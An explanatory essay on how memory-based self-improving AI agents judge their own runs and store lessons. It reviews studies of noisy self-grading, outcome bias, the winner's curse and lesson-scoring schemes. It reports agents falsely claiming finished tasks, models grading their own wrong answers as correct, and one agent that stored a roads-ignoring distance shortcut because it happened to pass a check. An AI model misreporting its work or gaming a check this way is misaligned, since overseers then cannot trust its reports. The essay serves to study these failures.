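In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), agents learn from both successful and failed runs, but only after each run ends. They work on websites and software bugs, where a reward rarely arrives after each step.

When a run ends, a language model judges it a success or a failure. For a web task, the model bases its judgment on the request, the agent's actions, the final state of the page and the agent's answer. It is the same model that runs the agent, with a different prompt.

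The label determines which instructions the model receives next. After a success, the model has to explain why the run worked and what strategy would be useful elsewhere, and after a failure, what went wrong and how to prevent it. In both cases it writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. It has to leave out the names of particular websites so that the lessons apply more widely.

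When a new task arrives, the program finds the past task whose description is closest in meaning and adds that task's lessons to the agent's prompt. The agent has to discuss whether each lesson is relevant before it acts. The program adds new lessons to the store but never merges or removes old ones.

In one example, a shopper asks for the date of their first purchase on a site. An agent without lessons looks at the list of recent orders and gives the most recent date. With ReasoningBank, the agent retrieves advice that leads it to open the full order history, where it finds the earliest purchase.

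The table gives the share of 684 WebArena tasks that agents completed with no memory, with Agent Workflow Memory and with ReasoningBank.

| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank also raised the share of bugs that agents fixed in SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are old now, but the gains appeared with all of them and on more than one kind of task.

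Adding lessons helped an agent only up to a point. On 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% without memory, 49.7% with lessons from one past run, and 44.4% with lessons from four. The researchers suggest that extra lessons bring conflicts and noise, which is a problem for a store that only grows. Luo and colleagues likewise report that errors spread through a memory that expands without limit.

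Successes accounted for most of the benefit. On the same shopping tasks, the agent completed 46.5% with lessons from successful runs only and 49.7%, or about six more tasks, with lessons from failures added. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper difference in tests of ReasoningBank and a newer system, SkillOpt, with the model Qwen3.5-27B. Lessons from successful runs improved performance on unfamiliar tasks more than lessons from failed runs did, and a mixture generally fell in between.

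There is good reason to learn from successes, because a successful run gives the agent a complete sequence of actions that worked, while a failed run leaves it to guess what would have worked. However, Zhao and colleagues drew the successful runs from tasks the agent had already solved in all three attempts and the failed runs from tasks it had failed in all three, so the difference may partly reflect the tasks.

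### When a model decides what succeeded

The reward in RefRea's experiments came from the game, but in ReasoningBank another model can decide whether a run succeeded, which brings back the problem of a model checking its own work. This judge has more evidence than a model rereading an answer, because it has a record of what happened on the website. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled only 72.7% of runs correctly on the shopping tasks.

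Ouyang and colleagues tested whether these errors matter by randomly flipping some of the correct labels to imitate judges of different accuracy. ReasoningBank performed best with perfect labels, but its success rate was similar at simulated accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. The researchers concluded that the method is robust to label errors.

That result is reassuring about performance, but it weakens the claim that success validated the lessons. If the store works about as well when a quarter of its labels are wrong, its benefit can't depend much on each label being right. The lessons might help because they contain sensible general advice, which a model could write after almost any run. The agent can also reject a lesson that looks irrelevant.

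Random errors probably do less harm than the errors that real judges make. A random flip is as likely to affect an obvious failure as one that looks like a success, but real judges are more likely to misjudge the failures that look like successes, and those errors can all bias the store in the same direction.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task but the state of the environment shows it hasn't. Rates ranged from 13% to 89%, depending on the model. These runs had a recognisable style, and model judges tended to reward it. With the same amount of human checking, simple classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge.

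Models can also overrate their own answers. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions, grade their answers, and store the answers and grades. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers checked the models' answers in slightly different ways, so these rates aren't strictly comparable.

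A stronger judge didn't solve the problem. When GPT-5.4 regraded Claude Haiku's answers, its grades had a correlation of only 0.29 with the truth, and it tended to err on the same answers that Haiku had overrated. Averaging three judges didn't help much, because they shared mistakes. A checker that looked up evidence reached a correlation of 0.76, and its errors had almost no relation to Haiku's. The judges lacked a separate source of information, which an environment can sometimes provide.

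Wrong labels can also multiply. Asadolahi and colleagues model a store in which a fraction p of the trusted answers are wrong. Reading wrong answers makes the agent more likely to produce new ones, so its error rate is

e(p) = e₀ + κp

where e₀ is the error rate with a clean store and κ measures how strongly bad entries affect the agent. Let ℓ be the chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer, and s the chance that it accepts a right one. The share of wrong answers among the new entries is then

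q(p) = e(p)ℓ / [ e(p)ℓ + (1 − e(p))s ]

The share of wrong answers in the store, p, settles where q(p) equals p. Suppose the agent is wrong 40% of the time with a clean store, and the judge accepts half of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. If stored answers had no effect on later ones, about 27% of the trusted answers would be wrong. With κ = 0.38, roughly what the researchers measured for an agent that writes database queries, the share rises to about 41%. The model is very simplified, but it shows how a store can end up with more wrong answers than you would expect from the judge's error rate alone.

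The lessons can contain mistakes, as well as the labels. Zhao and colleagues gave ReasoningBank only failed runs, without telling it that the runs had failed, and then read the lessons by hand. In 41.3% of the updates they reviewed from ALFWorld, and 34.0% from a customer-service benchmark, the lessons presented something that had contributed to the failure as good practice. For example, some praised an exhaustive search that had used up the agent's steps. Some lessons also lost the conditions that limited them, as when advice to go back before starting a new search became advice to always go back from a results page.

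Those percentages would probably be lower in ordinary use, where many of the runs really would be successes. But correct labels wouldn't remove every error. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) found that lessons based on chance failures could lead agents to choose a worse tool. Some systems, including SkillOpt, test a lesson on other tasks before keeping it.

A memory with unreliable grades can still be better than no memory. Asadolahi and colleagues' database agent wrote 52.4% of its queries correctly without a memory and 54.0% with one that it graded itself. The agent reached 56.9% when they used a separate check, which didn't need the correct answers, to lower the grades of suspicious entries. The check added 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 from the self-graded memory.

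## What one success or failure shows

An agent that stores a lesson after one good run treats that run as evidence of sound reasoning. The strength of this evidence depends on how often unsound reasoning would also have succeeded. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies this strength.

### From a result to a probability

Suppose a sound strategy succeeds on 90% of tasks and an unsound one on 50%, and a developer starts out thinking that a new strategy is equally likely to be either. These figures are invented for illustration. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the strategy is sound after one success:

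P(sound | success) = P(success | sound) P(sound) / [ P(success | sound) P(sound) + P(success | unsound) P(unsound) ]

= (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

After one failure instead, it is

P(sound | failure) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

One success raises the developer's confidence that the strategy is sound from 50% to 64%, which is hardly enough to call it validated. A success multiplies the odds of soundness by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, while a failure divides them by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so it takes three successes to make up for one failure.

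A success can be more informative than a failure. On a very hard task, a sound strategy might succeed 30% of the time and an unsound one 5%. If the agent's strategy is initially 50% likely to be sound, one success raises that probability to 86%, while one failure lowers it only to 42%. On a very easy task, where almost any strategy works, a success is almost no evidence that the strategy is sound.

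How likely a strategy is to be sound after a success also depends on how likely it was beforehand. If only one new strategy in ten is sound, a success in the original example raises the probability from 10% to just 17%. A low starting probability may be realistic. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for a task. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the model and task, were better than the version they were meant to replace. A helpful instruction isn't quite the same as a sound strategy, but the figures suggest that an agent's new ideas shouldn't be given a 50% chance of being sound by default.

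### Successes that share a flaw

Five successes in a row multiply the odds that the strategy is sound by 1.8⁵, or about 19, which raises the probability from 50% to 95%. This assumes the successes are independent, meaning that once you know whether the strategy is sound, the result of one run doesn't help you predict the next.

An agent's successes often aren't independent. Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest flight. It sorts the results by price and takes the top one, but the listed prices leave out baggage fees. The verifier also compares listed prices, so it accepts the booking, and it will accept later ones for the same reason. If everything that produced the first success is still in place, a second success is certain whether or not the strategy is sound. That success multiplies the odds by 1 / 1, so the probability stays at 64% however often the agent repeats the test. In practice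 something usually differs between runs, so repeats add a little evidence, but much less than independent successes would.

A developer usually won't know whether a hidden flaw of this kind exists. Suppose one unsound strategy in ten has a flaw that the verifier can never catch, while the other nine each pass half the time, independently. The table compares the three situations, starting from 50% in each.

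| Successes in a row | Independent successes | Same result guaranteed to repeat | One unsound strategy in ten always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 62% |
| 5 | 95% | 64% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 64% | 78% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 64% | 55% |

In the last column, a long run of successes eventually makes soundness less likely. A sound strategy should fail about one time in ten, so 20 successes without a failure start to suggest that the verifier can't reject the strategy. Under the same assumptions, nine successes and one failure give a 98% probability of soundness, compared with 78% for ten straight successes, because the failure proves that the verifier can reject this strategy.

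*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this effect in other kinds of evidence, such as police line-ups in which witnesses pick out a suspect. If 1% of line-ups are biased so that nearly every witness picks the suspect, guilty or not, then no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

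A long run of successes is suspicious only if sound strategies sometimes fail. Even if they almost never fail, such a run can't rule out a flaw that the verifier always misses.

### Keeping whatever scored best

A developer who tries several strategies and keeps the one with the highest score is selecting partly for luck, so that score tends to overstate how good the strategy is. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

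If a new version of a strategy is worse than the old one by the size of a typical measurement error, it will still score higher about 16% of the time. When it does, its score overstates its quality by an average of about 1.5 typical errors, so the developer records an improvement of about half a typical error even though the strategy got worse.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where models wrote four new versions of an instruction at a time and adopted the best one if it beat the current version. Each loop used the same test questions throughout, and the researchers separately scored the final instruction on 600 others. The loop's final score was on average 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test questions, depending on the task, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

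The loops could report progress when there was none. Starting from an instruction that already worked well, loops with 16 questions reported average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, but on the 600 other questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other. These experiments used short questions and fairly small models, not agents acting over many steps. But agents' results are usually noisier, which should make the winner's curse worse. An agent that keeps lessons only from successful runs is also selecting partly for luck.

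### Judging a decision by its result

People often treat a result as stronger evidence than it is. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose to perform a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. They knew the risks in both cases, so the result gave them no new information about the quality of the decision.

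The researchers called this *outcome bias*. Knowing about it doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. Seven of the last eight students said afterwards that outcomes shouldn't count, but their ratings showed the bias. The sample was small, but the same pattern appeared in four further experiments. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) revisited the first experiment with 692 participants and again found an effect.

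One of the later experiments paired poor reasoning with a win and good reasoning with a loss. A student bets on drawing a red card, first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then from an ordinary deck. A red first card makes the unknown deck look more promising, so switching away from it is a mistake, whereas switching after a black card makes sense. Yet when the student won both bets, 13 participants became more willing to let that student choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the student lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

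Baron and Hershey accept that a result is useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, or when the odds were unknown, as with the first deck. Outcome bias therefore doesn't contradict the Bayesian calculation. The developer in that example had no other information about the strategy, so they could learn something from its results. But someone who can read an agent's trajectory can often judge directly whether the agent's observations supported its thought. They may still learn something about the environment from the outcome, such as how reliable a tool is, but if they already have hundreds of records of that tool, one more result should barely change their estimate.

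### A lesson written after bad luck

Nakayashiki tested whether language models make this mistake when they write lessons for themselves. The study used 256 made-up scenarios, each with a routine job, such as exporting sales records, and two tools that could do it. A log showed how each tool had performed over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In one scenario, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. One more failure would be no reason to switch, since it would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%.

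In each scenario, a scripted agent used one of the tools, and the study assigned the result, either a success or a temporary error. A model then read the run and wrote a lesson, following ReasoningBank's instructions for successes or for failures. A new session of the same model was asked which tool it would use first next time. It could see the full log, the result of the previous run and one item from memory. The study tested eleven models and collected about 90,000 usable answers. Nakayashiki fixed and published the analysis plan before the main experiment.

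After the better tool had failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they read the lesson from that failure. They did so in only 0.4% of cases when the memory item was an irrelevant fact, although they still knew about the failure. The figure was also 0.4% when they read a lesson based on a success. The failure therefore did little harm unless the models read a lesson about it, even though that lesson added no facts about the tools to those in the log.

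The lesson alone also did little harm. When the same lesson followed a report that the better tool had succeeded, models chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. One published example suggests how the lesson and a failure combine. After a backup tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson to try the other tool immediately, within the same run. That advice is sensible just after an error, but in the next session the model applied it to the first choice of a new run. It picked a tool that had worked 196 times out of 365 over one that had worked 309 times, even though it mentioned in its stated reason that failures were independent. The study didn't count how often this happened, so this mistake may explain only some of the errors.

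Half of the logs included a note that failures were one-off events that didn't affect the next run. The lesson's effect (the extra rate of wrong choices after a failure, minus the extra rate after a success) was 4.2 percentage points with the note and 18.1 points without it. Without the note, a cautious agent might suspect that the tool was still broken, so some of the choices counted as wrong were arguably reasonable, and only the 4.2-point effect clearly reflects errors.

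### Differences between models, and two changes to the instructions

Models varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading the failure lesson. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 explained that an occasional failure was normal given the tool's record and recommended using the tool again.

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added an instruction to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, and to recommend something different only if the decision had been unsound. The second replaced the separate instructions for success and failure with a single neutral set, which included an instruction to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often the other eight models chose the worse tool after a chance failure.

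| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, neutral instructions | Lesson, with the added note | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
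| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |

The neutral instructions worked better on average, but they made almost no difference for Mistral Large 4, and Grok 4.7 did better with the note. The neutral version both removed the assumption that a failed run must contain a mistake and offered the option of changing nothing, so it is unclear which of these helped.

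In the tests of both changes, the better tool always stayed better, so a model that ignored every failure would have had a perfect score. In real use, a tool can break permanently, and the same instructions might then stop an agent from noticing.

Lucky successes did much less damage. When the scripted agent used the worse tool and happened to succeed, the models chose that tool in 0.4% of cases when given the resulting lesson and 0.3% when given an irrelevant fact. The log probably prevented this mistake by showing plainly that the tool was worse. ReasoningBank's failure instructions also encourage a change of plan after bad luck, a pressure its success instructions don't create. The study didn't test either explanation.

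The experiment covers only a small part of what an agent with a memory does. The models read a single stored lesson once, chose between two named tools and never ran the one they chose. A real store contains many lessons, which may reinforce or contradict each other. Each model also read only its own lessons, so a high error rate could come from writing lessons badly, reading them badly or both. The study didn't measure how often real agents face this situation. But the models had the complete record, which many real agents don't, and that makes the errors more worrying.

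### Running the same agent again

Chance also affects an agent's overall score, even before the agent starts learning from its own runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An agent based on DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on every one of five attempts. So if it solved a task once, it had about a 45% chance of solving it on all of the next four attempts. With the stronger Devstral 2, the figure was 77%.

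Adding a memory can increase this variation, because early luck affects which lessons the agent reads later. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank three times each on three sets of web tasks, using GPT-5-mini. They labelled the runs with the benchmarks' own scores, so the variation didn't come from a model misjudging success. Results varied more with a memory than without one in 17 of 24 comparisons. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, for example, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without a memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough measure of variation, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison.

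The order of the tasks mattered even more. In WebArena's usual order, ReasoningBank improved the average success rate by 1.5 points, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.23). When the researchers shuffled the tasks, it did 4.5 points worse than the agent with no memory. The usual order tends to put easier tasks first. Perhaps an agent that begins with easy tasks first stores lessons from real successes, while one that begins with hard tasks first stores explanations of its failures.

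Other studies have found similar instability. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods of learning from experience with three newer models, on the same tasks in three shuffled orders. On 50 customer-service tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 50% without a memory. With a memory system called A-Mem, it also averaged 50%, but with a standard deviation of 36 points across the three orders. This was an extreme case, and on coding tasks GPT-5.4 with A-Mem averaged 65.3% and varied by only about a point. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents through ordered series of trading tasks. When agents lost an earlier skill after learning from unrelated tasks, most of the loss came from a minority of the series.

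Some methods are more stable. *M⋆* (2026) describes a system that searches for a memory design suited to each kind of task. The system beat the strongest fixed alternative in 14 of 15 runs, with five runs on each of three benchmarks.

These results suggest that success on hundreds of tasks may not validate an agent's method. If the agent carries a memory from one task to the next, the same early luck affects all the results in that run. The results are therefore not independent, and a single long run may be closer to one test of the learning method than to hundreds.

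Ye and colleagues found a lesson that spread in this way. Some WebArena tasks ask for the distance or travel time between two places, and the map website didn't always load in time. One agent instead used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the Earth's surface and ignores roads. The estimate was sometimes close enough to count as correct, so the agent stored the method as a lesson. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent retrieved the lesson and used it on later tasks. Lucky successes did almost no harm in Nakayashiki's experiment, where the agent could see from a log how unreliable the worse tool was. The WebArena agent had no such log, and its memory recorded the formula as a method that had worked.

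## Marking a strategy unreliable after it fails

Suppose an agent has learned to search folders with a recursive function, which calls itself on every subfolder it finds. The function works on dozens of small projects, then crashes on one with thousands of nested folders because the program runs out of memory for unfinished calls. Under the rule, the agent should now trust the strategy less, but the rule doesn't specify what to do with the stored lesson.

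The agent could delete the lesson. That stops it from misleading later runs, but also discards the record of dozens of successes and the reason for the crash, so the agent may write the same lesson again. The agent could instead lower a score attached to the lesson. This keeps the advice, but a single score doesn't show that the failure involved deep folders, or how many trials it is based on.

Narrowing the scope to shallow folders keeps most of the information if depth caused the failure. If the agent blames the wrong condition, such as the programming language, it will avoid the method where it works and keep using it where it fails. The agent could also rewrite the lesson as a warning that recursion can crash on deep folders. A warning keeps the record of the failure but may lose the record of successes, and it doesn't tell the agent what to do instead.

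### Votes and success rates

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an early system, kept a vote count for each lesson. An agent attempted a set of training tasks and retried the ones it failed. GPT-4 then read the trajectories in batches and edited a list of lessons. Each new lesson started with two votes. GPT-4 could add a vote by agreeing with the lesson or improving its wording, and remove one by disagreeing. The program deleted any lesson that had no votes left.

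These votes were weak evidence about the lessons. The agent finished all its training runs before GPT-4 wrote any lessons, so the votes were based on GPT-4's opinion of whether a lesson fitted runs made without it, not on what happened when an agent followed it. GPT-4 also had instructions to vote against duplicates, so a lesson could lose votes just for repeating another.

The ExpeL agent completed 59% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 40% for ReAct. But it read examples of similar past successes as well as the lessons. It completed 55% with only the examples and 50% with only the lessons. The researchers didn't test a version without voting.

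Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Remember Me, Refine Me*, replaced opinions with results. Their system, ReMe, counts how often the agent has retrieved a lesson (f) and how often this contributed to a completed task (u). It deletes the lesson if

f ≥ 5 and u / f ≤ 0.5

Five uses is a small sample. If tasks succeed 60% of the time when the agent uses a lesson, there is a 32% chance that two or fewer of the first five tasks will succeed and the program will delete the lesson.

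The fixed threshold also doesn't account for how hard the tasks are. On AppWorld, the small model Qwen3-8B completed 15.0% of tasks without a memory and 24.7% with ReMe. A lesson that doubled the agent's chance of success from 15% to 30% would still have an 84% chance of deletion after its fifth use. On easy tasks, a useless lesson would stay in memory because the agent usually succeeds anyway.

In an experiment with Qwen3-8B on BFCL-V3, a test of how well models call functions, deletion barely changed the average success rate, which was 45.0% without it and 45.2% with it. The share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts rose more, from 64.7% to 68.0%. Storing lessons only from successful runs had a larger effect on average success, which was 44.3%, compared with 40.8% when the agent stored lessons from every new run.

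Cao and colleagues suggest that a single failed run often contains too little information to explain the failure. So after a failure, their agent writes a tentative lesson and retries the task up to three times. It stores the lesson only if a retry succeeds.

ReMe's thresholds come from *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested deletion with two kinds of verifier: a strict one that stood in for careful human checking, and a coarse one that relied on a language model. The same verifier decided which runs to store and which to delete later. The table shows success rates for three agents, which worked with medical records, driving and data from internet-connected devices.

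| Agent | Coarse verifier, no deletion | Coarse verifier, deletion | Strict verifier, no deletion | Strict verifier, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 31.4% | 32.0% | 38.9% | 42.7% |
| Driving | 37.0% | 34.0% | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| Connected devices | 60.7% | 53.1% | 63.3% | 67.7% |

Deletion helped all three agents when the verifier was strict, but it hurt two of them when the verifier was coarse, in one case by more than seven percentage points. The researchers explain that the language model had too little information about the tasks and sometimes misjudged runs, so the program deleted useful examples. A developer who doesn't trust the verifier may do better to keep a failed strategy than to delete it.

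### Scores that follow recent results

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, give each lesson a score, Q, and keep the lesson however low the score falls. After each run, the program updates the score of every lesson that was in the agent's prompt:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward from the run and α, which the researchers set to 0.3, determines how far the score moves. New lessons start at 0. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, three successes in a row raise a lesson's score to 0.30, 0.51 and then 0.66, and a failure after that lowers it to 0.46. The latest result has a weight of 30%, the one before it 21%, and so on.

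This makes the score respond quickly to new results but give little weight to old ones. A lesson that succeeds 97 times and then fails three times has a score of 0.34, barely above that of a lesson that has succeeded once. Zhang and colleagues show that if conditions stay the same, the variance of the score settles at no more than α / (2 − α) times the variance of a single result. With α = 0.3, this limit is 0.18 times, so the score is never much more precise than an average of the last five or six results, however long the lesson has been in use.

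For a new task, the program finds lessons from similar tasks and ranks them by similarity and score, weighted equally. Only the top three or five go into the prompt. A lesson's score changes only when it is used, so a few unlucky failures can keep a good lesson out of the prompt for a long time, unless the lessons above it also start failing or a new task is very similar to the one it came from.

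Agents made ten passes through the tasks in five benchmarks. On the last pass, they completed an average of 77.2% of tasks with MemRL, 73.6% with the next-best memory method and 63.1% without memory. Success rates also rose with a lesson's score, from 21.5% for the lowest-scoring lessons to 88.1% for the highest.

That correlation doesn't show that the high-scoring lessons caused the successes. A lesson that the agent retrieves mostly for easy tasks will get a high score regardless of its content. Every lesson in the prompt also receives the same reward, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

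MemRL's results support keeping some failures as warnings. About 12% of the memories with scores above 0.9 came from failed runs. In one of these runs, an agent tried to change the settings of a remote-login program with a text-replacement command. The settings were on lines that the program treated as comments, so the command had no effect. The agent wrote a warning to check for commented lines, and all 19 runs that later used the warning succeeded.

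A warning can earn a high score even when its account of the original failure is wrong. One such warning came from an agent that had failed to set up a user account and some files. The agent's explanation was that the commands had worked but printed nothing, which can't be why the run failed. The agent also advised checking the exit status of each command, which is good practice, and 55 of the 59 later runs that used the warning succeeded.

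### Beliefs instead of single scores

A success rate or a score like Q doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a lesson that succeeded in its only trial with one that succeeded in 97 of 100. The first lesson looks better by success rate alone.

A Beta distribution avoids this by describing a range of plausible success rates. It has two parameters, α and β (this α is unrelated to the one in MemRL). If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, which statisticians call a uniform prior, α is one plus the number of successes and β is one plus the number of failures. The mean and standard deviation are then

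mean = α / (α + β)

standard deviation = √( αβ / [ (α + β)² (α + β + 1) ] )

| Record | Success rate | Belief | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean after one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 trial | 100% | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 97 successes in 100 trials | 97% | Beta(98, 4) | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The lesson with the long record now has the higher estimated success rate, and one more failure hardly changes it. The same failure lowers the estimate for the new lesson to 50%. These estimates measure how often a lesson works. Judging whether its reasoning is sound requires a separate calculation, like the one about sound and unsound strategies.

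Xu and colleagues built a system called BEAM around beliefs of this kind. Instead of counting successes, BEAM trains a small language model, the *estimator*, to predict α and β from the current task and a lesson. The same lesson can therefore have a high mean for one task and a low mean for another, and the estimator can make predictions for a lesson that no agent has tried yet.

For each task, BEAM first finds the six lessons closest to it in meaning, and the estimator predicts a Beta distribution for each. BEAM then uses *Thompson sampling*, drawing one random number from each distribution and treating it as the lesson's value for this task. A lesson with a wide distribution can get a high draw, so the agent sometimes tries it even if its mean is low. BEAM combines the draws with the similarity scores, giving the draws more weight as the agent gains experience, and keeps up to three lessons.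 A language model condenses these into short guidance for the task, which the agent reads along with the lessons.

After the agent has answered, BEAM has to work out which lessons helped. It runs the task again without the first lesson, then without the second, and so on. If R is 1 when the agent succeeds with all the lessons and 0 when it fails, and R₋ᵢ is the result without lesson i, the contribution of lesson i is

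Aᵢ = R − R₋ᵢ

This is 1 if the agent succeeded only with the lesson, −1 if it succeeded only without it, and 0 if the lesson made no difference. BEAM then calculates a target for training the estimator:

yᵢ = λ(1 + Aᵢ)/2 + (1 − λ)(R + R̄ᵢ)/2

R̄ᵢ is the average result of the reruns that kept lesson i, and λ sets the balance between the lesson's own contribution and the success of the sets that included it. Training moves the estimator's mean towards the target and teaches the estimator to rank lessons by how much they contributed. Finally, the agent writes new lessons from its attempts.

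Suppose an agent succeeds with three lessons, fails when BEAM reruns it without the first, and still succeeds without the second or the third. With λ = 0.5, the target is 1 for the first lesson and 0.625 for each of the others. The reruns reduce the undeserved credit for the two lessons that made no difference, but both still get more than 0.5 because they were present when the agent succeeded.

Rerunning a task with and without a lesson can also mislead. If two lessons give the same advice, the agent can succeed with only one of them, so neither seems to contribute. If an agent succeeds half the time whatever it reads, a useless lesson will by chance look helpful in a quarter of comparisons and harmful in another quarter. Reruns also take extra computation, and they are possible only for tasks the agent can safely repeat, which excludes sending an email or placing an order.

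### What BEAM's experiments measured

Xu and colleagues tested BEAM on competition maths (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), Humanity's Last Exam, philosophy questions and hard programming problems. The agent worked through the problems in a fixed order and could use only lessons from earlier ones.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Flash, no memory | With MemRL | With BEAM | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no memory | With MemRL | With BEAM |
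|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 58.3% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 69.1% | 69.7% | 75.3% | 73.2% | 75.3% | 78.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.1% | 11.0% | 12.8% | 13.0% | 10.4% | 15.5% |
| Philosophy | 73.6% | 75.8% | 77.4% | 77.6% | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Programming | 31.1% | 28.4% | 35.1% | 25.7% | 27.0% | 31.1% |
| Average | 48.2% | 48.7% | 53.4% | 48.6% | 49.4% | 54.6% |

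The strongest competing method with both models was A-Mem, which averaged 49.5% and 52.1%. Part of BEAM's lead may come from extra attempts, since it answered each question three times and had a judge choose the best answer. The researchers gave MemRL and two other competing methods the same number of attempts and the same judge on the science and philosophy questions, and BEAM still did better. They didn't include A-Mem in that comparison.

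Several parts of BEAM seem to matter. In tests on three benchmarks, accuracy fell on each one when BEAM chose lessons by similarity alone, when it left out the condensed guidance, and when it compared using each lesson with using no lessons at all, rather than comparing the full set with the set minus that lesson. Accuracy also fell by an average of 1.8 percentage points without the part of training that moves the estimator's mean towards the target.

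The estimator also seems to learn something general about what makes a lesson useful. Training it first on another set of maths problems gave the agent an early advantage on AIME, although an estimator trained from scratch had caught up by the final third of the problems.

But none of these experiments tested whether using distributions helped, because none compared Thompson sampling with choosing the lessons that had the highest means. In the published formula, the estimator's only inputs are the task and the lesson, with no count of earlier trials, so it can reflect the difference between one success and 97 only indirectly, through its training. The experiments also measured accuracy but not whether the predicted ranges were right. BEAM's results therefore support judging each lesson in context more clearly than they support its estimates of uncertainty.

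The tasks were also all questions or programming problems with a single final answer. In a long task on a website, an agent can fail after reading a lesson for many reasons other than the lesson.

### Blaming a sound strategy

A sound strategy can lose trust because of a failure it didn't cause. Often, the agent carried it out badly. *DRIVE* (2026) describes a web agent that keeps separate stores for lessons about reasoning and lessons about operating web pages. A language model classifies each failure as a reasoning error or a page-operation error. It labelled 14 page-operation errors as reasoning errors, often because a pop-up had blocked the page and the agent then tried implausible actions that looked like poor reasoning. When the researchers deliberately swapped the labels, lessons ended up in the wrong stores and performance on later tasks fell.

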